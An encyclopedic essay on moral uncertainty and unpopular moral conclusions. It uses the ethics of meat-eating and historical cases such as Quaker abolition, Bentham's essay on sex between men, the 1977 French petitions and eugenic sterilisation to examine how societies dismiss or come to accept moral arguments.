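# Moral uncertainty and unpopular moral conclusions

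## What does it mean to take an unpopular moral conclusion seriously?

Moral uncertainty is being unsure what is right or wrong even when one knows all the relevant non-moral facts. It becomes pressing when an argument leads to an unpopular conclusion, a moral claim that most people in a society reject. The claim may be that a practice nearly everyone accepts is seriously wrong, or that something most people condemn is permissible. Ethics and moral epistemology (the study of how anyone could know a moral truth) both bear on how strongly a person should believe such a conclusion, whether they should look into it, and whether they should live differently because of it.

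Catholic theologians argued over a version of the problem in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill, 2024). Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits would allow an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, particularly in relation to abortion, and have given it sustained attention since Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

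### The case of meat

Few moral claims with serious defenders are as unpopular as the claim that raising and killing animals for food is gravely wrong. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports a May 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 8,937 US adults, in which 4% called eating meat morally wrong, 41% called it morally acceptable, and 54% said it was not a moral issue.

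The best-known argument for the claim is short. Doggett (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. It is wrong to cause animals pain in raising them for food when people have ready alternatives that involve neither that pain nor anything else particularly bad.
2. Industrial animal farming causes animals pain in just these circumstances.
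3. So industrial animal farming is wrong.

Buying a chicken is a different act from keeping one in a crowded shed, so the argument also has to connect the two. Most contemporary opponents of meat-eating therefore add that eating meat is related in some way to the wrong done in producing it, and that being related to that wrong in this way is itself wrong. A parallel argument objects to killing animals rather than to causing them pain. It applies even to farms where animals live well, but more philosophers dispute its first premise. Some hold that killing a creature is wrong only if it has a certain kind of mental life, such as one with long-term goals, and that farm animals lack this.

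Someone who has eaten meat all her life hears the argument from pain and looks for a premise to reject. She could say that animals have no moral status, but then beating a pet would be wrong only when it led to harm to people, and she doesn't believe that. She could say that farm animals would never have lived if nobody ate them, but she notices that the same reasoning would excuse breeding humans for their organs. She has no answer left, and she still can't believe that every family dinner of her childhood was part of a grave wrong.

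The philosopher Daniel Mullin describes a milder form of this conflict in *Confessions of a Conflicted Carnivore* (2013). He calls himself "of two minds" and worries about the pain that factory farms inflict, but he still eats meat. Many people feel no conflict. In *The Conscience of an Omnivore* (2020), published in Cato Unbound, Aeon Skoble replies to the suggestion that meat eaters know they are doing wrong but do it anyway. He writes that perhaps most of them simply disagree that it is wrong, and he argues that they are right.

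### Doubts about facts and doubts about morality

Some of the meat eater's hesitation may come from doubt about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) distinguish factual from moral doubt with the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do in either case, but she may not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

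Questions about meat can also be factual or moral. Whether insects feel pain and how often a slaughterhouse fails to stun its cattle are factual questions. Whether a painless death wrongs an animal that has lived well is a moral question, and knowing everything about the animal's life wouldn't settle it. For industrial farms, the factual part is close to settled. Doggett finds nobody in the current literature who accepts that animals feel but denies that these farms make them suffer. The philosopher Peter Carruthers can accept all of that and still disagree with a vegetarian on moral grounds, because he holds that animals lack moral status and that hurting them is therefore not wrong in itself.

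### Credence, intuition and custom

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. If the meat eater's credence that meat-eating is gravely wrong is 0.1, she thinks the claim is probably false but far from impossible. MacAskill and colleagues use such numbers without assuming that people's credences are precise. They also warn against inferring a credence directly from how certain someone feels. In the psychological research they cite, people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. MacAskill and colleagues expect overconfidence in ethics too, though nobody can check moral answers against an answer key.

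How sure someone is that an act is wrong differs from how wrong she thinks it is. In *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, Makins (2021) is equally confident that lying is wrong and that torturing an innocent person is wrong, but judges torture far worse. So a person can consistently say that eating meat is probably fine but that, if it is wrong, it is among the worst things people do. How sure someone is also differs from how easily her credence would change. A person who has heard little about the rights of insects may think it very unlikely that they have any, then read a great deal and end up with the same low credence, which is now much harder to change.

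The meat eater's sense that the conclusion can't be right is a moral intuition. *Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer 2008) describes two ways philosophers use that term. Some mean a belief that a person is justified in holding just because she understands it, as anyone who understands the claim that 2 is less than 3 is justified in believing it. Others, including Huemer, mean a seeming, which is a claim's appearing true or false to someone who considers it, before any reasoning. A claim can go on seeming true to someone who no longer believes it. Huemer's example is an axiom of early set theory, roughly that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. The axiom leads to contradictions, but it still seems right to people who know it is false. If the meat eater's intuition is a seeming, it may likewise stay just as vivid while her credence in the conclusion rises. How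 far such intuitions deserve trust is a separate question, and philosophers dispute it widely.

A counterintuitive moral conclusion is one that seems false on consideration, which is different from being unpopular. Evans and Corichi found that 23% of US adults accept that it is wrong to spank children and 75% do not, so that claim is unpopular in the United States. Yet it is easy to consider the idea that adults shouldn't hit children and find nothing in it that seems false. The reverse happens in criminal law. Legal systems commonly punish murder more heavily than an attempt that failed by luck, and few people protest. But when many of the people who accept this practice consider the underlying claim by itself, it seems false to them that two people who fired with the same intent deserve different punishments because one gun jammed.

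Popularity also varies from place to place. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 5% of adults in both Germany and Sweden call homosexuality morally wrong, compared with 39% in the United States, 93% in Indonesia and 96% in Nigeria. The conclusion that homosexuality is wrong is therefore unpopular in Sweden but widely held in Nigeria. Whether a claim is counterintuitive varies from person to person, and can depend on its wording. "Eating a chicken sandwich is gravely wrong" sounds false to most people, but "It is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure" does not.

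Both sides of the argument about meat draw on common-sense morality, the moral beliefs that most people in a society hold before philosophical reflection. It includes duties to keep promises, show gratitude and avoid injuring others, and the philosopher W. D. Ross thought its main convictions were knowledge from the start. It also includes the belief that eating meat is permissible. In *The Commonsense Case for Ethical Vegetarianism*, Engel (2016) argues that this belief conflicts with moral principles everybody already accepts, including some direct concern for animals. If he is right, meat eaters must give up either the belief or one of those principles.

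Common-sense morality consists of beliefs and an entrenched practice, meaning conduct that is widespread, thought normal, and supported by law, habit or interest. The conduct can continue after the beliefs have weakened, and meat-eating is an example. In *Day 4* of Huemer's dialogue about eating meat, a meat eater tells a vegetarian friend that the arguments sound reasonable but that giving up meat is too difficult. The friend asks whether $20 would be enough to make him order a vegetarian dish. He says it would, but that a single meal is easy and keeping it up for weeks is hard.

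### Whether a whole society can be wrong

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. It makes sense of the idea that nearly everyone might be mistaken about eating meat. Huemer points out that an act may be permissible no matter how many people share the intuition that it is wrong, and vice versa. He compares intuitions to observations, through which people learn about physical facts that exist whether or not anyone observes them. For a realist, a credence in a moral claim is a degree of confidence that it is true, as with any other claim. Realism doesn't make any particular unpopular conclusion more likely, though. Ross, for example, was a realist who accepted most of common-sense morality.

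Relativists hold that moral truth depends on the standards of a society. In the crudest version, whatever a society approves of is right in that society, so the few Americans who object to meat are wrong by definition. A relativist can avoid this result by appealing to the society's deeper values. The meat eater in *Day 4* does this when he suggests that slavery was wrong even where it was customary, because it conflicted with values of liberty and autonomy that people were applying arbitrarily. The vegetarian replies that factory farming conflicts with compassion in the same way. For this kind of relativist, moral uncertainty is doubt about what one's own society's values require, and moral error is a failure to apply those values consistently, so a perfectly consistent society could not be morally mistaken.

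Expressivists hold that a moral judgment expresses an attitude closer to a desire than to a belief, which makes moral uncertainty harder for them to explain. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that moral judgments vary in confidence, in the importance they attach to an act, and in stability over time, whereas desires seem to vary only in strength and stability. If the strength of someone's aversion to meat-eating reflects how bad she thinks it is, nothing is left to reflect how sure she is. MacAskill and colleagues think this problem is surprisingly hard for expressivists to solve, though perhaps not impossible.

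Makins argues that moral doubt is ambivalence, the state of being torn between two strong desires. In 1972 the psychologist K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the favourable and unfavourable sides of an attitude on separate scales, which distinguishes a person who is torn from one who doesn't care. Mullin's account of himself fits Makins's description rather well. The expressivist Simon Blackburn has proposed that someone who says "I may be wrong about this" is allowing that her moral attitude might not survive better information or more careful reflection. Critics have asked what "I may be wrong" could mean when the attitude is so deep that no such improvement would dislodge it. Most writers on moral uncertainty use the realist terms "truth" and "belief", but much of what they write can be restated in relativist or expressivist terms.

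### Four responses

Taking a moral conclusion seriously can mean raising one's credence in it, investigating it, acting on it, or urging others to act on it. These are easy to confuse. For example, someone who doesn't intend to give up meat may think she must deny that the argument for vegetarianism has any force, because she assumes that even a credence of 0.1 in its conclusion would commit her to campaigning for it.

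It can be right to raise one's credence in a moral conclusion without investigating it further. Suppose that a woman who has avoided all animal products for years, purely for her health, hears the argument from pain and finds it fairly good. Perhaps she should think its conclusion somewhat more likely. But a month of reading would be of little use to her, since she would eat the same meals whatever she decided. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the value of moral information, which, like other information, is most valuable to people whose choices it could change.

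A dairy farmer with a loan and two employees is in a different position. After one conversation, she gives the argument a credence of 0.05. Selling the herd would be very hard to undo, while studying the arguments on both sides would take only a few evenings. So she has good reason to investigate but, so far, much less reason to act.

The vegetarian in *Day 4* buys no meat, even from farms certified as humane. Whether it is permissible to kill an animal humanely for food depends on what gives a creature a right to life, and because the leading experts disagree about that, the vegetarian would rather err on the side of caution. But the vegetarian presses the friend only about factory farms, which supply nearly all animal products and which the vegetarian considers clearly wrong. A person can reasonably make a small sacrifice because of a doubt and still hesitate to demand the same of someone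 who doesn't share it.

The same character shows that action need not wait for an inquiry to finish. According to MacAskill and colleagues, it need not wait for belief either. They describe Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. The view she finds most plausible is that animal welfare has no moral value, but she also finds some plausibility in the view that it does. They think that Jane would in some sense act inappropriately if she chose the foie gras, since the risotto is at least as good on either view and better on one. (When the vegetarian dish costs her something, the decision needs arithmetic.)

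Other philosophers deny that Jane's doubts make such a difference. Tarsney and colleagues call this position externalism and name Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden among its defenders. On this view, what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs or evidence about non-moral matters, but not on her credences about the principles themselves. So if animal welfare has no moral value, Jane may have the foie gras despite her doubts.

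Mullin has given the argument about animals some credence and a fair amount of thought, but he has not acted on it. He says he already follows a restricted diet for his health and would rather people spent their moral effort on evils he considers much worse. A critic may find that a weak excuse, but its weakness would count against Mullin's conduct without affecting the argument. Likewise, a conclusion is no less likely to be true because people who urge it on others don't live by it. In a comment published by Econlib (2016), Huemer argued that if the failings of a view's advocates were the test of its truth, defenders of slavery who knew Thomas Jefferson could have concluded that slavery was probably right, since even Jefferson held slaves.

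## What became of moral conclusions that were once dismissed?

Quakers in Pennsylvania set out the case against slavery in 1688, but it took until 1776 for Philadelphia's Quakers to resolve to expel members who refused to free their slaves. In between, most people who heard the argument dismissed it, and nearly everyone now thinks they were wrong to do so. But nearly everyone also thinks eugenic sterilisation was wrong, although many of its supporters were better educated than the people who dismissed it.

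### Quakers and slavery

The Dutch and German Quakers of Germantown, near Philadelphia, were troubled to find English Quakers holding Africans as slaves. Four of them signed a protest, whose text appears in Empire and American Religion's *Germantown Protest* (2026). They argued mainly from rules that Quakers already professed. People should treat others as they would like to be treated, whatever their descent or colour, and no Quaker at sea wanted Turkish raiders to seize and sell him. Quakers also held that theft was wrong, so they ought not to buy anything stolen, and traders had stolen many of these Africans. A colony that allowed liberty of conscience ought also to allow liberty of the body. They added that reports of slaveholding were giving Pennsylvania a bad name in Europe and keeping settlers away. They also asked whether the enslaved didn't have as much right to fight for their freedom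 as their masters had to keep them enslaved.

The signers wanted anyone who disagreed to explain how Christians came to have such a liberty, but the meetings that received the protest offered no explanation. Mueller recounts in *Protest, 1688* that the quarterly meeting thought the matter "of too great a weight" to settle and sent the men on to the Yearly Meeting, the highest Quaker body in the area. The Yearly Meeting declined to judge because slavery had "so general a relation to many other parts". In 1696, after the Welsh Quaker Cadwalader Morgan wrote that he felt no freedom to buy a slave, the Yearly Meeting advised members not to encourage further imports of slaves, but it did not forbid such imports. The Germantown protest went unnoticed until 1844, so it probably persuaded few of the people who later changed the rules.

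In Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of*, the historian Marcus Rediker tells the story of Benjamin Lay, a dwarf and former sailor who had kept a shop in Barbados. There Lay saw an enslaved man kill himself to avoid another whipping. He reached Philadelphia in 1732 and found that most of its Quakers owned slaves, including at least three of the four men who led both the meeting and the colony. One winter Sunday he stood outside a meetinghouse with one bare leg in the snow. When Quakers warned him that he would fall ill, he told them they had no such pity for the half-clothed slaves in their fields. At the Yearly Meeting of 1738, he ran a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice and spattered the slaveholders with the juice.

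The Quaker leaders responded to Lay by condemning his conduct. Quakers had to submit their writings to a board of overseers before publication. Lay knew the board would reject his book against slave-keepers, so he took it straight to the printer Benjamin Franklin. Kaharas, in *Benjamin Lay*, identifies two serious offences: publishing without approval and criticising other Quakers in public. The Quakers disowned him in 1738, claiming that he had never truly been a member. Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers* also says they expelled him for publishing his criticisms rather than over whether they were true. Later writers still dismissed him as a madman, including David Brion Davis, a leading twentieth-century historian of abolition.

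John Woolman made much the same case and kept to the rules. When a dying neighbour asked him in 1756 to write a will leaving a slave to one of the man's children, he gently refused and persuaded the man to free the slave instead. Kaharas, in *Some Considerations*, notes that Woolman drafted his first essay against slavery in 1746 and gave it to the overseers in 1754. That year the Yearly Meeting issued an epistle condemning slavery on very similar grounds, chiefly the golden rule. In 1758 it barred members who bought or sold slaves from leadership positions and sent committees to reason with slaveholders in their homes. According to the American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery*, the Meeting forbade all buying and selling of slaves in 1774 and two years later told Quakers to disown anyone who resisted pleas to free their slaves. In 1780 Pennsylvania's legislature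 passed what Adam Matthew Digital describes as the first gradual emancipation act in the western hemisphere.

The golden rule was the main argument against slavery in 1688, 1738 and 1754, so it can't alone explain why the Quakers acted when they did. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958) gives most of the credit to Woolman's conscience, while Rediker stresses agitation from below and a campaign of purification meant to appease an angry God. War had also broken out on the frontier, and in 1756 the Quakers had given up control of the provincial government. Perhaps they found it easier to condemn slavery once they no longer governed the colony. They also had less to lose than Quakers in the Caribbean. Rediker estimates that one person in ten was enslaved in Philadelphia and almost nine in ten in Barbados.

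### Bentham's unpublished defence

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham judged laws by their effect on happiness, and in about 1785 he applied that test to sex between men, which English law punished with hanging. In *Offences Against One's Self*, Bentham (1978) wrote that he had been "tormenting" himself for years to find a sufficient ground for such severity and could find none. He reasoned that the act gave both partners pleasure and no pain, since both were willing. If one was unwilling, he considered it a different offence, a kind of rape. He also argued that nobody else had reason to fear becoming a victim, and that at worst the example would lead others into the same harmless act.

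Bentham then went through the usual objections. Montesquieu had suggested that the practice weakened men, but Bentham replied that the Greeks and Romans practised it widely and were famous soldiers. Voltaire had said that it would end the human race if everyone took it up. Bentham answered that less than a hundredth of men's sexual activity would be enough to keep up the population, and that if the objection were sound, monks deserved a worse death than the men the law condemned. He took the worry that women would lose husbands more seriously, but thought most of men's reasons for marrying would remain. He also thought "unnatural" meant little more than "uncommon". *Gloomy terrors or the most intense pleasure?* (Schofield, 2014) describes later manuscripts in which he took on scripture too and argued that the crime of Sodom was gang rape.

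Disgust was a harder problem for Bentham because he counted every pain, and so had to count the pain of people who were revolted. He admitted this, but answered that their revulsion rested on prejudice, which argument could reduce, and that anyone who thought it a good enough reason to burn men could not consistently condemn the Spaniards for burning Moors. Sverdlik (2024), in *Bentham’s Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780*, notes that a difficulty remains. The pain of enough disgusted people might outweigh the pleasure of a few, and Bentham never shows that it couldn't.

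Hardly any of Bentham's contemporaries saw this argument, and none refuted it. In 1779 he asked the secretary of a Swiss society offering a prize for a penal code whether entrants should state their views on such crimes openly. He never published his own views, and Schofield reports that he expected them to ruin his reputation. The New Republic's *The Improlific Appetite*, a review of Louis Crompton's book on the period, counts five bouts of writing by Bentham on the subject between 1774 and 1824. In one manuscript, which the London Review of Books quoted in 1985, Bentham recalls a judge who was visibly delighted after sentencing two men to hang for the offence. England hanged fifty men for it between 1805 and 1832, and carried out the last such executions in 1835.

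Bentham's 1785 essay was not published until 1978, so the reformers of the 1950s and 1960s had to make the case again. A government committee chaired by John Wolfenden concluded in 1957 that private morality was not the law's business, and critics of the old law pointed out, as Bentham had, that it helped blackmailers. The judge Patrick Devlin objected that a society may defend its shared morality and should not ignore deep and genuine disgust. Parliament sided with Wolfenden in 1967 and legalised private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales.

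Bentham's argument rests on both partners being willing, so it needs an account of who is able to consent, but he left that question badly unsettled. Sverdlik reads the essay as a defence of sex between consenting adults, but many of its Greek and Roman examples concern boys, and The New Republic mentions a passage where Bentham suggests that a private pupil might learn better from a tutor who was attracted to him.

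### The French petitions of 1977

In January 1977 *Le Monde* printed an open letter supporting three men who had spent more than three years in custody awaiting trial for sexual offences against children under 15. Its 69 signatories included Jean-Paul Sartre, Simone de Beauvoir, Roland Barthes and Gilles Deleuze. That May about 80 people, this time including Michel Foucault, Jacques Derrida and the child psychoanalyst Françoise Dolto, asked the commission revising the penal code to decriminalise consensual relations between adults and children under 15.

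Their reasoning was close to Bentham's. They said that the men had used no violence and that the children had consented. They also accused French law of contradicting itself, since it let courts hold a 13-year-old responsible for a crime but denied that the same child could make sexual choices. But lawmakers could also have resolved that inconsistency by having courts treat young offenders more gently. The petitioners' greater mistake was to treat a child's agreement as free when the other party was an adult, often one the child admired.

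The 1977 petitions did their signatories little harm at the time. The novelist Gabriel Matzneff, who later said he had drafted the January letter, published accounts of his sex with teenagers. When the Canadian writer Denise Bombardier rebuked him for them on French television in 1990, much of literary Paris mocked her, and Philippe Sollers, who had signed in 1977, publicly insulted her. Opinion turned decisively only in 2020, when the publisher Vanessa Springora described in *Le Consentement* how Matzneff had begun a sexual relationship with her when she was 14 and he was about 50, while the adults around them looked on. The former ministers Jack Lang and Bernard Kouchner have since disowned their signatures. In 2021 the French parliament set 15 as the age below which an adult generally cannot claim as a defence that a child consented.

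In the same period, activists including Guy Hocquenghem, who had also signed the petitions, fought to equalise the age of consent, which French law set higher for homosexual acts than for heterosexual ones. Parliament equalised it in 1982, and few people now regret the change. The same people appealed to the same ideal of sexual freedom in both campaigns, but later opinion accepted only one of their conclusions.

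### Eugenic sterilisation

Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In the early twentieth century they included university presidents, biologists, doctors, socialists and feminists, and they saw themselves as bringing science to a question that others had left to sentiment and religion. They argued for compulsory sterilisation on the grounds that the "feebleminded" passed on their condition and that institutions spent large sums caring for them. A small operation, they said, would spare the public this expense and spare future children the condition.

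Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty American states followed. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, about a third of them in California. Nazi Germany passed its law in 1933 and sterilised roughly 400,000 people. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 between 1935 and 1975. Some of them asked for the operation, and many agreed under pressure.

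Opponents had both traditional and scientific objections. G. K. Chesterton ridiculed the movement in *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922). Pope Pius XI declared in *Casti Connubii* (1930) that the state has no direct power over the bodies of people who have committed no crime. In 1931 the British House of Commons voted 167 to 89 against letting a member introduce a bill for voluntary sterilisation.

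The scientific objection came from within genetics. Suppose a condition affects one person in 100 and is recessive, so that only people with two copies of a gene have it. The gene then has a frequency of 0.1, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and most copies are in healthy carriers, who would not be sterilised. If nobody with the condition ever has children, the frequency after *n* generations is 0.1 / (1 + 0.1*n*). Reducing the condition to one person in 1,000 takes about 22 generations, and reducing it to one in 10,000 takes 90, or more than 2,000 years. The geneticist R. C. Punnett published calculations of this kind in 1917, ten years before *Buck v. Bell*. "Feeblemindedness" was also not a single-gene condition. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later found that Carrie Buck, the woman at the centre of the case, had done normally at school, and that her daughter, whom witnesses had called defective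 as a baby, had made the honour roll.

Neither this nor the example of Nazi Germany stopped the programmes quickly. North Carolina carried out most of its sterilisations after 1945. American states repealed their laws or stopped using them mainly in the 1960s and 1970s, as courts and activists pressed particularly for the rights of patients, poor women and Black women.

### The reasons people gave

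The people who dismissed these four conclusions drew on much the same stock of reasons, whether or not they were right to dismiss them.

| Reason | Against a conclusion that most people now accept | Against a conclusion that most people still reject |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | The jurist William Blackstone called sex between men a crime against nature | Pius XI held that people may use their bodies only for natural ends, which ruled out sterilisation |
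| Scripture | Slaveholders cited Leviticus; churchmen cited Sodom and Saint Paul | Churches that condemned all sex outside marriage condemned what the 1977 signatories defended |
| Economic ruin | Liverpool merchants said that ending the slave trade would ruin their port | No clear example; the eugenists themselves argued from cost |
| Ridicule | Critics of Lay treated him as a madman | Chesterton mocked the eugenists |
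| Disgust | Most of Bentham's contemporaries found sex between men revolting | Most people find sex between adults and children revolting |

Both sides of one dispute even cited scripture. The Germantown Quakers and Lay relied on the golden rule, and the epistle of 1754 cited the law of Moses, which punished man-stealing with death. People also ridiculed both Lay and Bombardier, though Bombardier was defending what most people believed. If people give a reason about as readily against true conclusions as against false ones, hearing that reason is very little evidence of whether a conclusion is true. Four cases are far too few to measure how often each reason goes with a correct dismissal, and whether disgust is ever evidence of wrongdoing is a separate question.

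Predictions of ruin differ from other objections because they can be true without refuting the moral conclusion. Liverpool prospered after Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807, but Jamaica's sugar output fell steeply after emancipation in the 1830s. If every planter in the Caribbean had gone bankrupt, that would have been a reason to plan the change carefully, and perhaps to help people who lost their living, but it would not have shown that the planters had a right to own people.

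A more useful question is whether the objector can name someone whom the conclusion would wrong. Opponents of eugenics could point to the patient on the operating table, and opponents of the 1977 petitions could point to the child. Blackstone classed sex between men as an offence against personal security, but Bentham complained that he never said whose. Still, the question is easier to answer with hindsight. Voltaire thought sex between men would wrong the human race, and slaveholders warned that freed slaves would murder white families. These were factual claims, and people had to check them before they could tell whether the victims were real.

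### Why the record gives no success rate

Famous dissenters who turned out to be right are poor evidence that unpopular moral arguments usually win in the end, because historians write about few of the dissenters who failed. Suppose that in 1800 a thousand people each argued for a moral conclusion that their neighbours rejected, and that later generations accepted 20 of these conclusions. If historians wrote only about those 20 and five failures that did spectacular harm, their readers would see an acceptance rate of 80%, when the true rate was 2%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

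Some of the missing cases would move the figure in the opposite direction. The Germantown protest disappeared for more than a century, and Bentham's essay went unread for almost two centuries. Other people must have reached sound conclusions but burned their notes or never dared to write any.

It is also unclear which conclusions to count. Lay is famous for opposing slavery, but he also refused to eat meat, and most Americans still disagree with him about that. Schofield reports that Bentham defended infanticide in some circumstances, partly out of sympathy for unmarried mothers whom society drove into prostitution. Sverdlik reports that Bentham also defended judicial torture in a case where it was the only way to save a hundred innocent people from torture. Bentham reached both conclusions through the same habit of asking whether a practice does more harm than good. People who cite him as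 ahead of his time are generally thinking of only some of his conclusions.

Deciding who was right is also difficult because people today judge by their own standards. Zhou (2023), in *Moral Progress, Judgments, and Genealogy*, cites the American politician John C. Calhoun, who believed slavery had raised Africans to a higher physical and moral state than ever before, and so saw enslavement as progress. Zhou warns against "selective adoption", which means building a theory from the testimony that fits what one already believes and ignoring the rest. Zhou proposes tracing how each side came to its view in a particular case and comparing how trustworthy the two processes were. That seems a fair test for slavery, whose defenders owned the slaves and rarely had to listen to them, but it gives no general figure for how often dissenters are right.

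### What moves moral opinion

Philosophers who study moral progress disagree about how much arguments contribute to it. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer lists several drivers, including new knowledge, social movements, technology, the growth of societies, and people trying out new ways of living together. He locates progress more in institutions than in individual minds. The Quakers fit this view fairly well, since by 1776 a Quaker slaveholder who had never accepted the golden rule argument had to act on it anyway or leave. Huemer gives moral insight a larger role, and has argued that many societies drifted towards liberal values over the long run mainly because people gradually came to see what is true. Zhou distrusts this and other sweeping explanations, and prefers to examine each change separately.

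The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson examined British abolition in a 2014 lecture, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*. She argues that power distorts the moral reasoning of those who hold it, so polite argument seldom persuades them. Petitions, boycotts and slave revolts forced the powerful to justify themselves to people they had been able to ignore. Emancipation was then an experiment that tested the claim that freed people would not work or live peacefully.

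Historians have disagreed most about the role of self-interest in abolition. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its sugar colonies lost their economic value. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable and growing when Parliament abolished it. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. If they are even roughly right, self-interest cannot be the main explanation for British abolition, though it may well explain why British and American slaveholders resisted for so long.

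Arguments seem to have influenced the direction of these changes much more than their timing. The Quakers had their argument for 70 years before they disciplined anyone over it. States went on sterilising people for half a century after Punnett published his arithmetic. But the causes on Sauer's list can also help a bad conclusion gain acceptance. The eugenists had learned journals, an energetic reform movement and state treasuries that stood to save money, and they got their way for several decades. The French signatories had the country's best-known philosophers on their side, and several signatories recanted only after people who had been children at the time began to publish what had happened to them.

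## How likely is it that an accepted practice is gravely wrong?

History provides a good deal of evidence about how often whole societies are morally wrong, though nobody can use it to determine how often moral dissenters are right. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) uses this evidence to argue that Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. Williams doesn't claim to know which practice it is.

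### What counts as a moral catastrophe

Williams calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe when it meets three conditions. First, it must be serious, so if it consists in harming people, the harm must be closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. Second, it must be large in scale, so a single wrongful execution doesn't qualify. Third, many members of the society must share responsibility for it. Williams thinks responsibility for slavery extended to Americans who owned no slaves but used what slaves produced, and responsibility for the Holocaust extended to Germans who supported the Nazis for the sake of the economy. The practices he has in mind would seriously victimise about a million people a year, or be comparably bad in some other way.

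A society with all the right moral principles could still commit a catastrophe because it was wrong about a fact, such as which animals feel pain. Williams compares an antisemite who falsely believed that all Jews belonged to a conspiracy with one who falsely believed that genocide was a just punishment for rejecting Jesus. He finds neither much guiltier than the other. His question therefore covers factual mistakes as well as moral ones.

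### The argument from other societies

Williams challenges his readers to name one other society that avoided oppressive discrimination, needless war and routine torture. He admits he is no historian, but doubts that there is one. He also suspects that many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans owned slaves and crucified people, yet they considered themselves civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had abolished human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they had no idea how much more was to come. Williams thinks people today are in the same position, and so probably have serious blind spots too.

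Nick Beckstead draws a similar inference in his doctoral thesis, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *wrong by induction*. He stresses that people in the past were wrong even about things they were very confident of. If he is right, our confidence that an accepted practice is harmless is weak evidence that it is, unless we have some reason to think our confidence is better founded than theirs was.

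The argument depends on the assumption that the present is like the past. John Danaher (2019), in *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?*, considers this the more vulnerable premise but accepts it, because he thinks it would be arrogant to suppose that anyone now has a complete understanding of morality. Given the errors of earlier generations, Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress*, likewise see little reason to believe that people can now discern all the moral facts. But a society could fall well short of complete moral knowledge without committing a catastrophe. For example, it might have ended every practice as bad as slavery and still be wrong about inheritance tax or the care of elderly parents.

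Williams replies that his parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. The first generation to get everything right, he says, will most likely have parents who got nearly everything right. So the present generation probably still makes some moral errors, but this doesn't show that any of them are on the scale of slavery.

### Moral progress as evidence

Huemer (2016) gives more grounds for optimism in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He argues that societies have been converging for centuries on liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half are now. Slavery, once accepted in many societies, is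 now illegal everywhere.

Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have gradually come to see it. Biological evolution is too slow to explain changes that took decades. If the end of slavery, the spread of votes for women and the decline of torture each had a separate economic explanation, it would be a coincidence that they all fit one moral outlook. On his account, culture and emotion distort everyone's moral judgment, but some people's less than others'. These people hold slightly better moral views than their neighbours, and some of them have the influence to persuade others. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but would not tolerate atheists. Once Europeans had accepted this limited toleration, it was easier for later reformers to extend it to atheists.

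Huemer's critics mostly accept that values have changed, but they explain the change differently. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) argues that the trends are not independent. Campaigns against slavery and against racism were linked from the start, and movements for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights. Countries also imitated, pressured and negotiated with each other, as they did over the Universal Declaration of Human Rights after the Second World War. In *Contra Huemer On Morals*, Scott Alexander (2015) compares the spread of liberal values to the spread of neckties. Important people now wear ties from France to Nigeria, even though ties are not the objectively correct fashion. He adds that someone using Huemer's method in 1750, after three centuries of European conquest, could have concluded that colonialism was a moral truth.

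The critics also offer causes that have nothing to do with moral insight. Robin Hanson (2015), in *Testing Moral Progress*, points to wealth, because nations tend to change their values in predictable ways as they grow richer. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, points to self-interest and empathy. Most people dislike being dominated, so they demand better treatment when they have the power to get it, and people who are safe find it easier to sympathise with strangers. Hopster cites historical research which found that people had long questioned the morality of slavery, but that campaigns to abolish it succeeded only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. If causes like these can produce agreement, then agreement is evidence of truth only if there is further reason to think that people reached it reliably. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*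 makes this objection to an earlier version of the argument by Michael Smith.

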